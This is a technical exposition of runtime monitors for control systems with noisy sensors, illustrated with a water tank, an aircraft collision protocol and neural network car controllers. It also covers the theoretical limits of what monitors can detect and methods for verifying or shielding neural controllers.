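The one-Δ and three-Δ controllers use the same sensor. One Δ is needed to control the tank with an imprecise sensor, and the other two are needed to certify the result at runtime. A controller's safety proof may assume that successive readings come from one tank whose level obeys x' = f, but the monitor's soundness proof cannot, because the monitor exists to check that assumption.

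The largest permitted flow falls quickly as the sensor bound Δ grows. At a reading of 9, it is 0.35 for Δ = 0.1, 0.2 for Δ = 0.2, and 0.05 for Δ = 0.3. With Δ = 0.4 it is −0.1, so the controller has to drain a tank that is probably far from overflowing. Engineers who are unsure of their sensor therefore cannot simply double Δ as a precaution.

Even with Δ = 0.2, the controller must drain the tank at any reading above 9.4, and at 9.8 it must drain at least 0.2 per second. It can do this because the outlet can remove one unit per second. If Δ were greater than 1, the valves could not deliver a flow that satisfies the limit near the top of the tank, so the controller could not be contraction-safe there.

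Theorem 3 assumes exact readings, and Theorem 4 has no separate variable for the delivered flow. A real tank has both sensor error and actuator disturbance. Including both in the same worst-case calculation gives f ≤ (m − ŷ − 3Δ)/ε − d, where the right-hand side is 0.15 for the numbers used here.

### An aircraft with an uncertain speed

The running example in Mitsch and Platzer's paper is a protocol for avoiding collisions between two aircraft at the same altitude. One aircraft, the ownship, can fly straight or turn in a circle. The other, the intruder, flies straight at a constant speed. The model places the ownship at the origin and describes the intruder by its relative position (x, y) and heading θ. The ownship may continue straight ahead if

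```
v_i·sin θ·x − (v_i·cos θ − v_o)·y  >  v_o + v_i
```

where v_o and v_i are the speeds of the ownship and the intruder. Let the ownship fly at speed 1, and let the intruder be 3 units directly ahead, crossing at a right angle. The condition becomes 3·v_i > 1 + v_i, so the intruder's speed must exceed 0.5. A slower aircraft would not clear the path in time.

If the ownship measures a speed of 0.55 with an error of up to 0.1, the measured value passes, but the true speed could be as low as 0.45, which fails. In the extended protocol, the controller has to test the condition for every speed compatible with the measurement. Since the expression is linear in v_i, testing the slowest and fastest speeds is enough. The slowest speed fails here, so the ownship must turn, and the protocol's separate condition for turning holds at all of these speeds.

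The derivation also produces a check on the readings. Because the intruder's speed is constant in the model, two successive measurements can differ by at most 2Δ, here 0.2. A larger jump raises an alarm.

### Drift

The pairwise monitor keeps only the last reading. Suppose the speed sensor shows 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74. Each reading differs from the previous one by 0.08, so every pair passes, but no constant speed can be within 0.1 of both 0.50 and 0.74.

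How far can things go before the pairwise monitor notices? Each satisfied check allows the new reading to differ from the model's prediction by 2Δ. Over n checks, the readings can move 2Δn away from what the model predicts. The true value may differ from the reading by another Δ at each end, so the total is

```
2Δn + 2Δ = 2Δ(n + 1)
```

Mitsch and Platzer prove this bound. For the speed sensor with three checks, the bound is 0.8, which is more than the speed itself. For the tank with Δ = 0.2, ten checks allow a deviation of 4.4, nearly half the tank's capacity.

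This does not contradict Theorem 4, because the tank's controller responds to each new reading and contraction-safety keeps every compatible level below the brim, however the level got there. But the monitor provides very little evidence about whether the tank still follows its model, and a slow leak can continue for as long as the controller compensates for it. The problem is worse when safety depends on a constant, such as another aircraft's speed when deciding whether to cross its path. Mitsch and Platzer conclude that a system with only the pairwise monitor must leave room for the entire deviation, which restricts how it can move.

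In the paper's illustration, the intruder flies at a constant speed of 0.5 and the error bound is 0.1. The measurements first scatter around the true speed, as expected from a working sensor, then begin to drift at the sixth and seventh time steps. The pairwise monitor accepts both of these measurements and raises its alarm only at the eighth step, when a single jump exceeds 0.2.

### The rolling estimator

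The remedy is a *rolling estimator*, which carries a range of possible true values from one check to the next. At each new reading, the monitor shifts the old range by the change that the model predicts and keeps only the part that is compatible with the new reading:

```
new range = (old range + modelled change)  ∩  [ŷ − Δ, ŷ + Δ]
```

If nothing remains, no single history of true values fits both the model and the readings, and the monitor raises an alarm. The model predicts no change in the intruder's speed, so the range does not shift in the example:

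| Reading | Speeds compatible with this reading | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.84 | empty: alarm |

The monitor does not need to store past readings, because the two ends of the range contain everything it uses from them. However, the alarm does not show whether the intruder is accelerating or the sensor is drifting.

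For a constant quantity, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the highest and lowest readings so far differ by more than 2Δ, a limit that no longer grows with the number of checks. Slow drift still takes time to detect. If the readings rise by 0.01 per check, the alarm comes only at the twenty-first check after the first. Mitsch and Platzer note that robustness methods, which measure the margin by which a system satisfies a specification in order to tolerate small disturbances, cannot detect gradual sensor drift at all.

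Ordinary sensor noise helps the estimator. If the true speed is 0.50 and the monitor allows for an error of 0.1 either way, a first reading of 0.42 gives a range of 0.32–0.52, and a second reading of 0.57 narrows it to 0.47–0.52. A single reading of exactly 0.50 would give a wider range, 0.40–0.60.

**Theorem 5** extends the safety guarantee to a monitor with a rolling estimator. Contraction-safety now applies to the values in the estimator's current range, which never extends more than Δ from the reading and is usually narrower. In the tank, the controller has to protect only the levels in this range, so it may set the flow up to (m − top)/ε, where "top" is the range's upper end. At a first reading of 9, the top is 9.2 and the limit is 0.4, twice what the pairwise monitor allowed. If the range has narrowed so that its top is 9.0, the limit is 0.5, the same as with an exact sensor.

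The narrower range requires an additional premise. The theorem states that the true value lies within Δ of each reading, but the last step of Mitsch and Platzer's proof assumes that it lies in the current range. In the leaking tank, the first condition holds but the second fails. The range is 8.8–9.2 at the first reading. After two seconds at a commanded flow of 0.4, the monitor shifts it to 9.6–10.0. The new reading of 10.0 is compatible with 9.8–10.2, so the monitor keeps the overlap, 9.8–10.0. This range is not empty, every level in it is safe, and the monitor is satisfied, but the real level is 10.2.

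The narrower range is reliable only if the hidden level has moved as modelled, and the monitor can check this only with inexact readings. Theorem 4's certificate does not depend on this assumption. A cautious design would therefore keep the controller's margin of 3Δ and use the rolling estimator only to raise alarms earlier. Any pair of readings that the rolling monitor accepts would also satisfy the pairwise monitor, so Theorem 4 still applies.

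### Five case studies

At runtime, a monitor cannot search through all possible true values. *Quantifier elimination* replaces a condition such as "there is a y such that ..." with an equivalent one that does not mention y, such as the tank's condition with 2Δ. General procedures are slow on large formulas, so Mitsch and Platzer first split the formula with two rules. If the model offers alternatives, such as flying straight or turning, the prover eliminates y from each alternative separately. The elimination also excludes parts that do not mention y, which are common because a controller can base its decisions only on readings.

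Mitsch and Platzer applied the method to five models and derived monitors that allow for sensor error. Besides the flight protocol and a water tank, they used earlier verified models of train control, freeway traffic and a ground robot that avoids obstacles. Size is again the number of operators:

| Model | Size before elimination | Size after elimination | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
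| Flight protocol | 102 | 169 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Water tank | 35 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Train control | 137 | 206 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Road traffic | 208 | 877 | not simulated | not simulated |
| Ground robot | 513 | 10,980 | not simulated | not simulated |

With exact sensors, the monitors for the tank, the train and road traffic have 19, 74 and 197 operators. Allowing for sensor error makes them roughly three to five times as large, but a computer can still evaluate them easily. In an earlier version of the paper, the monitors with sensor error had 302 operators for the tank and 1,479 for the train. The splitting rules and further simplification probably account for much of the reduction since then.

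Checking the safety proof and deriving the monitor took about 4 seconds for the tank, 11 seconds for the train and just under two minutes for road traffic. The robot took about 32 minutes, including 19 for quantifier elimination. The method becomes difficult with the robot because elimination made the formula more than twenty times as large, even though the model has only 15 variables.

Precision is usually defined as the share of alarms that were justified, and recall as the share of violations that raised an alarm. In the simulations, the flight and train monitors raised no false alarms, and about 6% of the tank monitor's alarms were false. These figures are encouraging because the monitors remain useful despite sensor noise.

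The flight monitor's recall of 0.81 means that it missed nearly one violation in five. The missed violations were probably departures from the model rather than losses of safety, which would be consistent with the monitor being sound. When a departure is smaller than the sensor error, the readings can still fit the model. Under Theorem 4, the monitor may accept such readings because contraction-safety already covers the states the system may actually be in. The recall figure measures how well the monitor detects a wrong model, which the certificate does not guarantee.

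### The premises

With sensor error, the certificate from a satisfied monitor is that J, and therefore the safety condition, held for the true values at every reading so far. It depends on the following:

- Every reading lies within Δ of the true value, and the engineers know Δ.
- At the start, J holds for every true value compatible with the first reading. Checking the initial condition at the measured value alone is not enough.
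- Someone has proved the model contraction-safe, with the same Δ and the same interval ε that the monitor uses.
- Readings arrive exactly ε seconds apart.
- The monitor reads the model's other variables exactly, and whatever the model leaves unchanged stays unchanged in reality.
- If the actuators are imprecise, the safety proof covers every disturbance up to the bound d, and J does not mention the delivered value.
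- If the safety argument uses the rolling estimator's narrower range, the hidden quantity has moved as modelled.
- The monitor's software computes the condition correctly.

As before, proving safety between readings and after the latest one also requires assuming that the plant follows its model or stays within a known distance of it.

The monitor checks the timing because its condition includes t = ε, so a late reading raises an alarm. This is sound but inconvenient when readings often go missing. For such cases, Ghosh and André's tool MoULDyS checks a system's safety from a log with noisy and missing samples. It does not need the system's internal design, but it does need a *bounding model*, a linear model with uncertain coefficients that covers everything the system might do. The tool uses this model to rule out impossible behaviour between samples, which reduces false alarms. A bounding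 model that is too narrow would therefore undermine the result, just as a Δ that is too small would.

Software errors are a smaller but real concern. The patent notes that rounding in ordinary floating-point arithmetic can produce a wrong verdict, and it proposes interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds instead. The VeriPhy tool goes further and turns a monitor into machine code with a proof of correctness. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), which applies VeriPhy to a vehicle that accelerates and follows curved paths, still lists faulty sensors and actuators among the cases in which some guarantees are lost.

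The sensor bound is the most demanding premise. Mitsch and Platzer call a sensor *non-faulty* if its error stays within Δ, and all their results on sensor error assume such a sensor. Suppose the tank's sensor sticks at 9 when the true level is 9. The controller sets a flow of 0.15, which is within its limit of 0.2, and the level rises by 0.3 every two seconds. At each check, the predicted reading is 9.3 and the actual reading is 9.0. The difference is below 2Δ = 0.4, so the pairwise monitor is satisfied every time. After eight seconds the level is 10.2 and the tank has overflowed, even though the controller is contraction-safe and the plant followed its model exactly.

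The rolling estimator does better in this case. Its range is 8.8–9.2 at first and 9.1–9.2 after two seconds. After four seconds the shifted range is 9.4–9.5, which does not overlap 8.8–9.2, so the monitor raises an alarm. The true level is then 9.6, and draining the tank still prevents an overflow.

This success depends on the commanded flow. If the controller sets the flow to zero, the model predicts a constant level, and a stuck sensor reports one. A slow leak into the tank could then fill it while both monitors remain satisfied. The readings would be identical to those from a tank with no leak and a working sensor, so no monitor that uses only these readings could distinguish the two cases.

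Mitsch and Platzer suggest that *sensor fusion*, which combines several sensors to detect faults and correct outliers, can satisfy the premise in practice. A second, independent level sensor would expose one that had stuck at 9. The fused value still needs its own error bound, which depends on assumptions about how the sensors fail, for instance that they do not all fail together. Engineers can often obtain such a bound for a float in a water tank from calibration and the physics of the device, but there may be no proven Δ for a neural network that estimates distance from a camera image.

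## What no monitor can decide when two states look alike

When the flow is zero, a leaking tank with a stuck sensor gives the same readings as an intact tank with a working sensor. Two situations are *indistinguishable* to a monitor if they produce the same observations, even if they differ in any hidden state, including the condition of the sensor. A monitor computes its verdict only from its observations, so it must return the same verdict in both situations, whatever algorithm it uses.

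Suppose every reading so far has been 9.0 and the controller now issues a command to fill the tank at 0.2 per second. If the level really is 9, the command is safe. If the sensor has stuck and the level is 9.9, the tank overflows half a second later. The monitor receives the same readings and command in both cases, so if it is sound for both, it must raise an alarm in the second and therefore a false one in the first. If the first case occurs a thousand times as often as the second, the monitor raises a thousand false alarms for every justified one.

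Some situations look alike only for a while. In an example by Bollig, a system emits the signal p at every step, and a hidden error may occur at one of them. An observer can detect every error if the signal changes to r two steps later, but none if the signal stays at p forever. In an intermediate case, the signal changes after every error, but the wait can be arbitrarily long. An observer still detects every error eventually, but a fallback that must act before a deadline can't rely on this detection.

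### When two states look nearly the same

Real sensors are noisy, so two situations often produce similar readings rather than identical ones. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit for this case. Their monitor sits between a controller and the actuators and decides which actions to admit, so a refusal corresponds to an alarm. (The same paper also proves when engineers can replace the controller without redoing the safety argument.)

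Take an action that is safe in situation x and unsafe in situation x′. "Safe" means that the action keeps the system within its safety condition and leaves the fallback able to work. Three numbers describe the monitor's position:

- α is the largest probability, in x′, with which the monitor may admit an unsafe action.
- β is the largest probability, in x, with which it may refuse the safe action.
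- δ is the *total-variation distance* between the two observation laws, that is, between the probability distributions of everything the monitor observes in x and in x′. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two laws give to the same event. It is 0 if the laws are identical and 1 if the observations always reveal which situation holds.

The theorem states that

```
α + β + δ ≥ 1
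```

The proof takes three lines:

1. The action is unsafe in x′, so the monitor admits it there with probability at most α.
2. The monitor decides from its observations, so the probability of admitting the action can be at most δ higher in x than in x′. In x it is therefore at most α + δ.
3. By the definition of β, the monitor admits the action in x with probability at least 1 − β. So 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

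If δ = 0.1 and the designers tolerate α = 0.05, then β is at least 0.85, so the monitor has to refuse the safe action at least 85 times in 100.

In the tank, a difference of 0.04 in the level is enough to create this situation. Suppose the level is either 9.40 or 9.44, and the controller asks for a flow of 0.29 over two seconds. The level rises from 9.40 to 9.98, which is safe, or from 9.44 to 10.02, which is not. If the sensor's error is uniformly distributed between −0.2 and 0.2, the readings lie between 9.20 and 9.60 in the first case and between 9.24 and 9.64 in the second. A reading below 9.24 has a probability of 0.1 in the first case and 0 in the second. No other event differs more in probability between the two cases, so δ = 0.1.

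A monitor that admits the command whenever the reading is below 9.26 reaches the limit exactly. It admits the unsafe command with probability 0.02/0.40 = 5% and the safe one with probability 0.06/0.40 = 15%. If the designers require α = 0, the threshold drops to 9.24 and the monitor refuses the safe command 90% of the time.

Waiting for more readings can help if the level holds still and the errors are independent. In that case, n readings give δ = 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so after 22 readings a monitor with α = 0 could refuse the safe command less than 10% of the time. But a sensor bound only limits each error to at most Δ and does not imply that the errors are independent. A level of 9.40 with a constant error of +0.04 always gives the same readings as a level of 9.44 with no error. For such a pair δ is 0, and Wan and colleagues show that α + β ≥ 1 then holds for any number of observations.

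Letting the monitor experiment with the system resolves some of these cases, but not all. If the controller drains the tank at 0.3 per second for two seconds, a working sensor should show a drop of about 0.6. A sensor stuck at 9.0 shows no drop, and the difference exceeds the pairwise monitor's tolerance of 0.4. But a sensor that always reads 1.0 too low passes this test, because its reading falls by the right amount. Unless the tank runs dry, changing the flow cannot distinguish a level of 9 with an accurate sensor from a level of 10 with this one.

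### Three ways out

A system with hidden states may still be safe, even though the theorem rules out resolving the ambiguity during operation. Wan and colleagues list three alternatives.

Designers can exclude the dangerous situation in advance. If a mechanical float valve shuts every inlet at a level of 9.5, the tank can't reach 9.9 while the sensor is stuck at 9.0, so the monitor need not allow for that case. The certificate then depends on the valve. Assuming a sensor bound of Δ = 0.2 likewise excludes a level of 9.9 when the reading is 9.0.

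A second option is to allow only actions that are safe in every situation consistent with the observations. In the example with levels of 9.40 and 9.44, reducing the flow from 0.29 to 0.28 gives a final level of 9.96 or 10.00. Both are within the limit, so the monitor can allow the action without determining the starting level. The theorem does not apply to this action because it concerns actions that are safe in one situation and unsafe in the other. The contraction-safe controller uses this approach for all levels within Δ of the reading. This reduces performance, but by less as the range narrows, so a better sensor lets such a controller issue more aggressive commands without making them safer.

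Sometimes no ordinary action is safe in every situation that remains possible. For example, a ground robot's camera may show an obstacle in a corridor but not whether it blocks the left or the right side. Each steering direction is safe in only one of these cases. The robot must then use its fallback, which here is stopping. The fallback helps only if engineers have verified it for both cases, so it is in effect another action that is safe in both, kept in reserve.

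Designers who want safety in every situation they have not excluded have only these options. Others may deliberately accept a small α and use the inequality to calculate how many needless refusals they can avoid by doing so.

### Reports that get lost, reordered or corrupted

So far we have assumed that every reading reaches the monitor. But many monitors run on a different machine from the system they watch, and the connection between them can make two different histories look alike. In *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021) ask which properties a monitor can still check if the channel loses, corrupts, repeats or reorders messages. They mention the Mars Science Laboratory rover, whose messages arrive out of order, some of them days late.

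They call a property *immune* to a kind of noise if the noise never changes a verdict of true or false, or turns one into "inconclusive" or back. A single verdict is *trustworthy* if it is correct whenever the monitor gives it, even though other verdicts may not be. Their example is a property of the form "a happens at some point". Reordering doesn't matter, because a is somewhere in the record either way. Loss does matter, since the channel may drop the only report of a. But if the report arrives, a did happen, so the verdict "true" stays trustworthy. The same reasoning gives the other rows here:

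| Property | Channel reorders reports | Channel loses reports | Channel corrupts reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump starts at some point | immune | "true" is trustworthy | neither true nor false is trustworthy |
| The tank never overflows | immune | "false" is trustworthy | neither |
| The inlet stays closed until the outlet opens | neither | neither | neither |

The second row is a problem for safety because a certificate needs a record that proves there was no overflow. If the channel loses reports, a report of an overflow proves that the tank overflowed, but the tank may also have overflowed when the record contains no such report.

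Corruption is the worst case. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, prove that the only properties immune to it are those whose verdict never depends on the reports. By corrupting one report after another, a channel can turn any record into any other of the same length, and the verdict on an immune property must stay the same after each change. Assuming that noise occurs only once doesn't help much, because Kauffman and colleagues prove that a property is immune to one such change if and only if it is immune to any number of them.

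If the channel corrupts at most l reports, a monitor can still certify a bound on a count by testing a stricter condition than the one it certifies. Ferguson and colleagues show that a monitor that has recorded an event k + l times can certify that it happened at least k times, and that no weaker test is enough. To certify that a relief valve opened fewer than five times when up to two reports may be wrong, the monitor must have recorded fewer than three openings. The limit l serves the same purpose for counts as Δ does for levels, and both are assumptions.

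Monitors cannot decide some properties even with a perfect channel. Bollig calls a property *monitorable* if, whatever the observer has seen so far, some further observations would settle whether it is true or false. "The pump keeps restarting forever" is not monitorable unless something else is known about the pump, because after any finite record it might restart forever or never again. Under the definition for hidden events, the verdict is "true" only if the property holds in every run that fits the observations, "false" only if it fails in all of them, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

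### Why a third verdict is necessary

*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that no monitor can be *sound*, *decisive* and *available* at once when its evidence comes from several machines and someone can suppress messages. A sound monitor's all-clears and violation reports are never wrong, a decisive monitor never answers "unknown", and an available monitor answers by every deadline. Even a cleverer monitor therefore cannot rule out inconclusive answers without risking a wrong answer or a missed deadline.

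The proof uses two runs that the monitor cannot distinguish. Suppose three robots must never all enter a zone during the same minute, and each robot reports its own entry. In one run all three enter, but somebody jams the third robot's report. In the other run only the first two enter. The monitor receives the same two reports in both runs. If it must output a verdict by the deadline and "unknown" is not allowed, it either gives a false all-clear in the first run or reports a false violation in the second.

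A monitor that outputs only "satisfied" or an alarm can still be sound in the sense used here, because it also raises the alarm in inconclusive cases. But whoever receives the alarm can't tell a violation from a missing message, so they don't know whether to stop the robots or perhaps ask for the report again.

Much therefore depends on whether the monitor can detect missing evidence. If every robot numbers its reports and number 7 arrives without number 6, the monitor can detect the gap. Numbering alone does not reveal a lost final report, and a robot that sends nothing may be idle or jammed. Kekatos and colleagues solve this by having each robot send a short message in every time window, stating the highest number it has used. If that message does not arrive in time, the monitor treats the robot's evidence as unavailable. This design must assume a limit on how long messages can take, since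 otherwise a late message looks like a missing one. In fault tests on a robot swarm with a language model as its planner, the design gave no false all-clear, while a simpler coordinator gave three.

### Checking the sensor bound

The sensor bound is also an assumption, so an assumption monitor ought to check it. That check requires other observations, which have their own error bounds.

A second level sensor is the obvious way to tell such states apart. If both sensors stay within Δ = 0.2 of the true level, their readings differ by at most 0.4. If one sticks at 9.0 while the other rises to 9.6, the 0.6 difference proves that at least one has broken its bound, but not which. When the readings differ by at most 0.4, one sensor may still have broken its bound, but as long as the other has not, their average is within 0.4 of the true level. With an error bound of 0.4, the contraction-safe controller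 already has to drain the tank at a reading of 9.

A third sensor lets the controller use the original bound again, even while one sensor is stuck. If at most one of the three is faulty, the middle reading either equals a working sensor's reading or lies between two of them, so it is within 0.2 of the true level.

Both designs rely on redundant sensors not failing together. Suppose each sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year. If failures are independent, the chance that two particular sensors both fail that year is one in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, the chance is at least one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher.

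Identical sensors are especially exposed to such causes. Suppose all three measure the pressure at the bottom of the tank and convert it to a level by assuming the tank contains water. If someone refills it with a liquid that is 10% less dense, a true level of 10 produces a reading of 9.0 on every sensor. Because the readings match, comparing them will never raise an alarm. The monitor cannot distinguish this tank from one filled with water to a level of 9, even with a fourth pressure sensor.

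An ultrasonic sensor above the surface would distinguish the two states, because it measures the distance to the liquid regardless of density. Foam may mislead it, but foam doesn't affect the pressure sensors in the same way. Ferguson and colleagues prove a similar result for channels. Suppose one channel may swap two neighbouring reports and another may corrupt a single report, and both deliver "inlet closed, outlet open, pump on". The monitor can't confirm even the first event from either channel alone, but it can confirm the first two from both together, because no single swap looks like a single corruption. If both channels could make the same swap, the second would add no information.

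Assumptions about messages lead to the same kind of regress. Kekatos and colleagues assume that robots report their own actions honestly, and note that catching a robot that under-reports requires an independent witness. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) assumes that nobody tampers with messages, and proposes to secure this by attaching a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the message) for the receiver to check. The check works as long as an attacker who alters a message cannot also produce a matching code.

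Each added check is worthwhile if its own assumption is better supported than the one it replaces. Eventually, though, the engineers have to justify an assumption by means other than monitoring, such as calibration.

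## A satisfied monitor around a neural network controller

Suppose engineers have calibrated the sensor in a water tank and described the tank's physics with one equation. Only the controller has no written description, because it is a *neural network*. Such a network computes its output in layers of simple units. Most networks in this section use ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Training sets the weights, and reading them reveals very little about what the network will do at a water level that was not in its training data.

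This is the favourable case for monitoring, because the controller monitor works for any controller. For the tank with m = 10 and ε = 2, its formula is

```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (10 − x)/2
```

Engineers can use this formula to override the network, restrict its choice, or prove before deployment that the network never violates it. Each use yields a different certificate, and all three assume exact sensor readings unless stated otherwise.

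### Overriding a command

If the network commands a flow of 0.8 at a level of 9, the monitor can discard the command and drain the tank instead. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a tool that generates a program for this, called a sandbox, from a model with a safety proof. In each round, the sandbox

1. obtains a command from the unverified controller;
2. evaluates the controller monitor, and substitutes the fallback's command if the check fails;
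3. sends the result to the actuators;
4. reads the sensors and compares the new readings with the model of the physics.

The sandbox is proven to keep the system safe as long as the comparison in step 4 succeeds. If the comparison fails, the program exits the loop and runs the engineers' own recovery code, and safety is no longer guaranteed. The certificate therefore covers the closed loop (controller, monitor, fallback and plant together) until the first failed check on the physics. It does not cover the network's own behaviour, and the network may issue a bad command in every round.

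The proof extends to the machine code, which uses interval arithmetic, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. The sandbox treats "unknown" as a failure, so rounding can cause a needless override but cannot let a bad command through. The guarantee also assumes that the program does not run out of memory and that the unverified controller cannot write to the sandbox's memory.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the method on a small robot that drove towards an obstacle at up to 25 centimetres per second. One of their controllers was designed to speed up near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from it, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. The distance sensor could be off by 3 centimetres, but the proof assumes exact readings, so the experimenters added a safety margin of about 3 centimetres.

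### Restricting the choice

Many networks score each possible action instead of producing a single command. At a level of 9, a network might give 0.6 to a flow of 0.8, 0.3 to a flow of 0.4, and 0.1 to draining at full rate. If the monitor rejects the flow of 0.8, a simple override would drain the tank. A *shield* instead selects the best-scoring action that passes the monitor, here a flow of 0.4, which is probably closer to what training rewarded.

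Shields can also protect a system during *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and receives rewards for good results. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a shield can sit in front of the learner and supply a list of safe actions, or sit behind it and correct unsafe choices. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combined such a list with a model monitor and called the result *justified speculative control*. It follows two rules:

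- If the last step fits the model, the learner may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor.
- If the last step does not fit the model, the learner may choose any action.

The argument for the second rule is that the list of safe actions comes from the model, so once the model has failed, those actions are no longer proven safe and the learner may do better without the list. Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the learner reaches is safe if the model describes the environment accurately. With a known-safe fallback, the result extends to the trained controller. Like VeriPhy's certificate, the guarantee concerns the closed loop, but here a failed check on the physics lifts the restriction to listed actions.

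The certificate does not guarantee that a controller does its task, or that it avoids crashes when the theorem's premise is false. Fulton and Platzer tested trained controllers in a simulated cruise control, starting each from 12,848 situations in which it could still avoid a crash. After 100,000 training steps, an ordinary learner crashed from 10,492 of them and the shielded learner from none. But from 12,375 starting points, or 96%, the shielded car braked so often that it lost the car it was supposed to follow. In another experiment, the simulator violated the theorem's premise by shifting the car's relative position in 5% of steps, and the shielded learner crashed from 5 starting points.

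### Proving the network safe before deployment

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method for checking the network itself. Engineers start from a model with a safety proof, then search for a state in which the invariant J holds but the network's command violates the controller monitor. If no such state exists, the same induction as for the tank shows that the system stays safe for any length of time, provided the physics follows the model.

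A network with a single ReLU unit is enough to show the search. Let it set the flow to

```
f = max(0, 4 − 0.4x)
```

The limit (10 − x)/2 equals 5 − 0.5x, and 4 − 0.4x stays at or below it for every level up to 10. So this network passes at every level from 0 to 10, and no controller monitor has to run beside it. If training had produced 4.1 instead of 4, the command would exceed the limit at every level above 9, and tests only at levels up to 9 would miss the fault. At 9.5, for example, the network would set a flow of 0.3, and two seconds later the level would be 10.1.

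The certificate here guarantees that the network's command passes the monitor for every state in J. Combined with the proof about the plant, this gives safety of the closed loop, but only if the physics fits the model, which a model monitor is still needed to check. The proof about the network also treats it as a function of exact real numbers, while a computer evaluates it with rounding. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses that gap.

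Other verifiers follow the network and the physics together, step by step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, points out that their approximation errors accumulate at each step, which limits them to a fixed period of time. Induction avoids this because it examines only one round. It can also include sensor error. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) treats a neural-controlled car that must never leave the road, assuming its sensor is off by at most 0.25 units and the wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time.

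The search is hard for realistic monitors because they contain squares, such as the one in v²/(2b), and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' tool, now called NCubeV, divides the possible inputs into regions, approximates the nonlinear conditions with linear ones, and passes the simpler problems to an existing verifier. The approximation can produce false counterexamples. A ReLU network is a linear function wherever the same units are active, so the tool removes false counterexamples by substituting that function for the network and checking the exact condition. In theory, the procedure therefore reports a violation if and only if one exists.

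Teuber and colleagues applied the tool to networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, each with 270 ReLU units. They assumed that the other aircraft flies level and excluded the advice "clear of conflict". Under these conditions, they proved the networks' advice safe for two of the eight possible previous instructions. Each proof took about 20 minutes. For the other six, they found thousands of counterexample regions. In one case, the network first advised a climb, then reversed its advice, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. If the other aircraft may climb or descend, even the two verified cases have counterexamples, so their certificates depend on the assumption of level flight.

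### The highway study

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer tried all three uses on one problem, a highway scenario from the ABZ 2025 conference. The organisers had published a written specification of the scenario, a simulator called highway-env and trained networks. In the part of the study that tests networks, a car with a neural controller follows another car in one lane. The front car may brake or accelerate at any moment, within its limits.

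Let x and v be the position and speed of the controlled car, and x_o and v_o those of the front car. L is the length of a car. The controlled car can always brake at a rate of at least b, the front car at up to B, and the controller runs at least every T seconds. Besides requiring that the cars do not touch now, the invariant requires

```
x + v²/(2b) + L  <  x_o + v_o²/(2B)
```

This means that if both cars braked from now on, the controlled car as weakly as the model allows and the front car as hard as it can, they would stop without touching. Any action other than braking uses up additional distance before the next decision. If the car keeps moving until then, an acceleration a requires the monitor to add

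```
(a/b + 1) · (a·T²/2 + v·T)
```

to the left side. Take two cars at 20 metres per second, with b = 3, B = 5, L = 5 and T = 1. The invariant requires their positions to be more than 31.7 metres apart. Keeping the same speed for another second requires 51.7 metres, and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared requires 66.7. At a distance of 60 metres, the controller may therefore hold its speed but not accelerate.

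KeYmaera X checked the main proof for this case in about 15 seconds. The proof covers trips of any length and allows reaction time and braking power to vary within their bounds.

### A "brake" command that accelerates

The networks that came with the case study choose between braking, idling and accelerating. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's configuration for these networks, it lowers a target speed by 5, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 and the target is 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up.

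A proof that such a network always chooses "brake" in time would be mathematically correct but would not make the car safe, because it relies on the assumption that the surrounding software turns that choice into a deceleration of at least b. A controller monitor that reads only the network's choice relies on the same assumption. A model monitor would detect the problem at the first step where the network chooses "brake" and the measured speed rises, because the model predicts that the speed will fall.

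Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network with a setting in which the three actions control the acceleration directly. They searched it with NCubeV and started simulations from the counterexamples. In the default traffic, the front car follows a formula for ordinary driving and seldom brakes hard. In the braking scenario, it makes an emergency stop, and the controlled car can brake only at the guaranteed minimum rate. A second network, which they trained after seeing these results, is included here:

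| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the search | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from counterexamples, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from counterexamples, braking scenario | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled runs, braking scenario | 996 | 0 |

The first network had driven flawlessly in its training simulation, but crashed in 99.6% of the sampled runs in the braking scenario. All these runs began in states that satisfy the invariant, so timely braking should have prevented the crashes. In the default traffic, the network had rarely encountered a braking car and had always had full braking power, which is not guaranteed under the specification.

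With either the override or the shield, the same network had no crashes in 1,000 runs of the braking scenario. Its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5, close to the 17.6 it earned without a monitor in default traffic. The shield let the car idle in 6.3% of time steps and the override never did, but their average rewards were the same, so the wider choice of actions brought no measurable benefit here.

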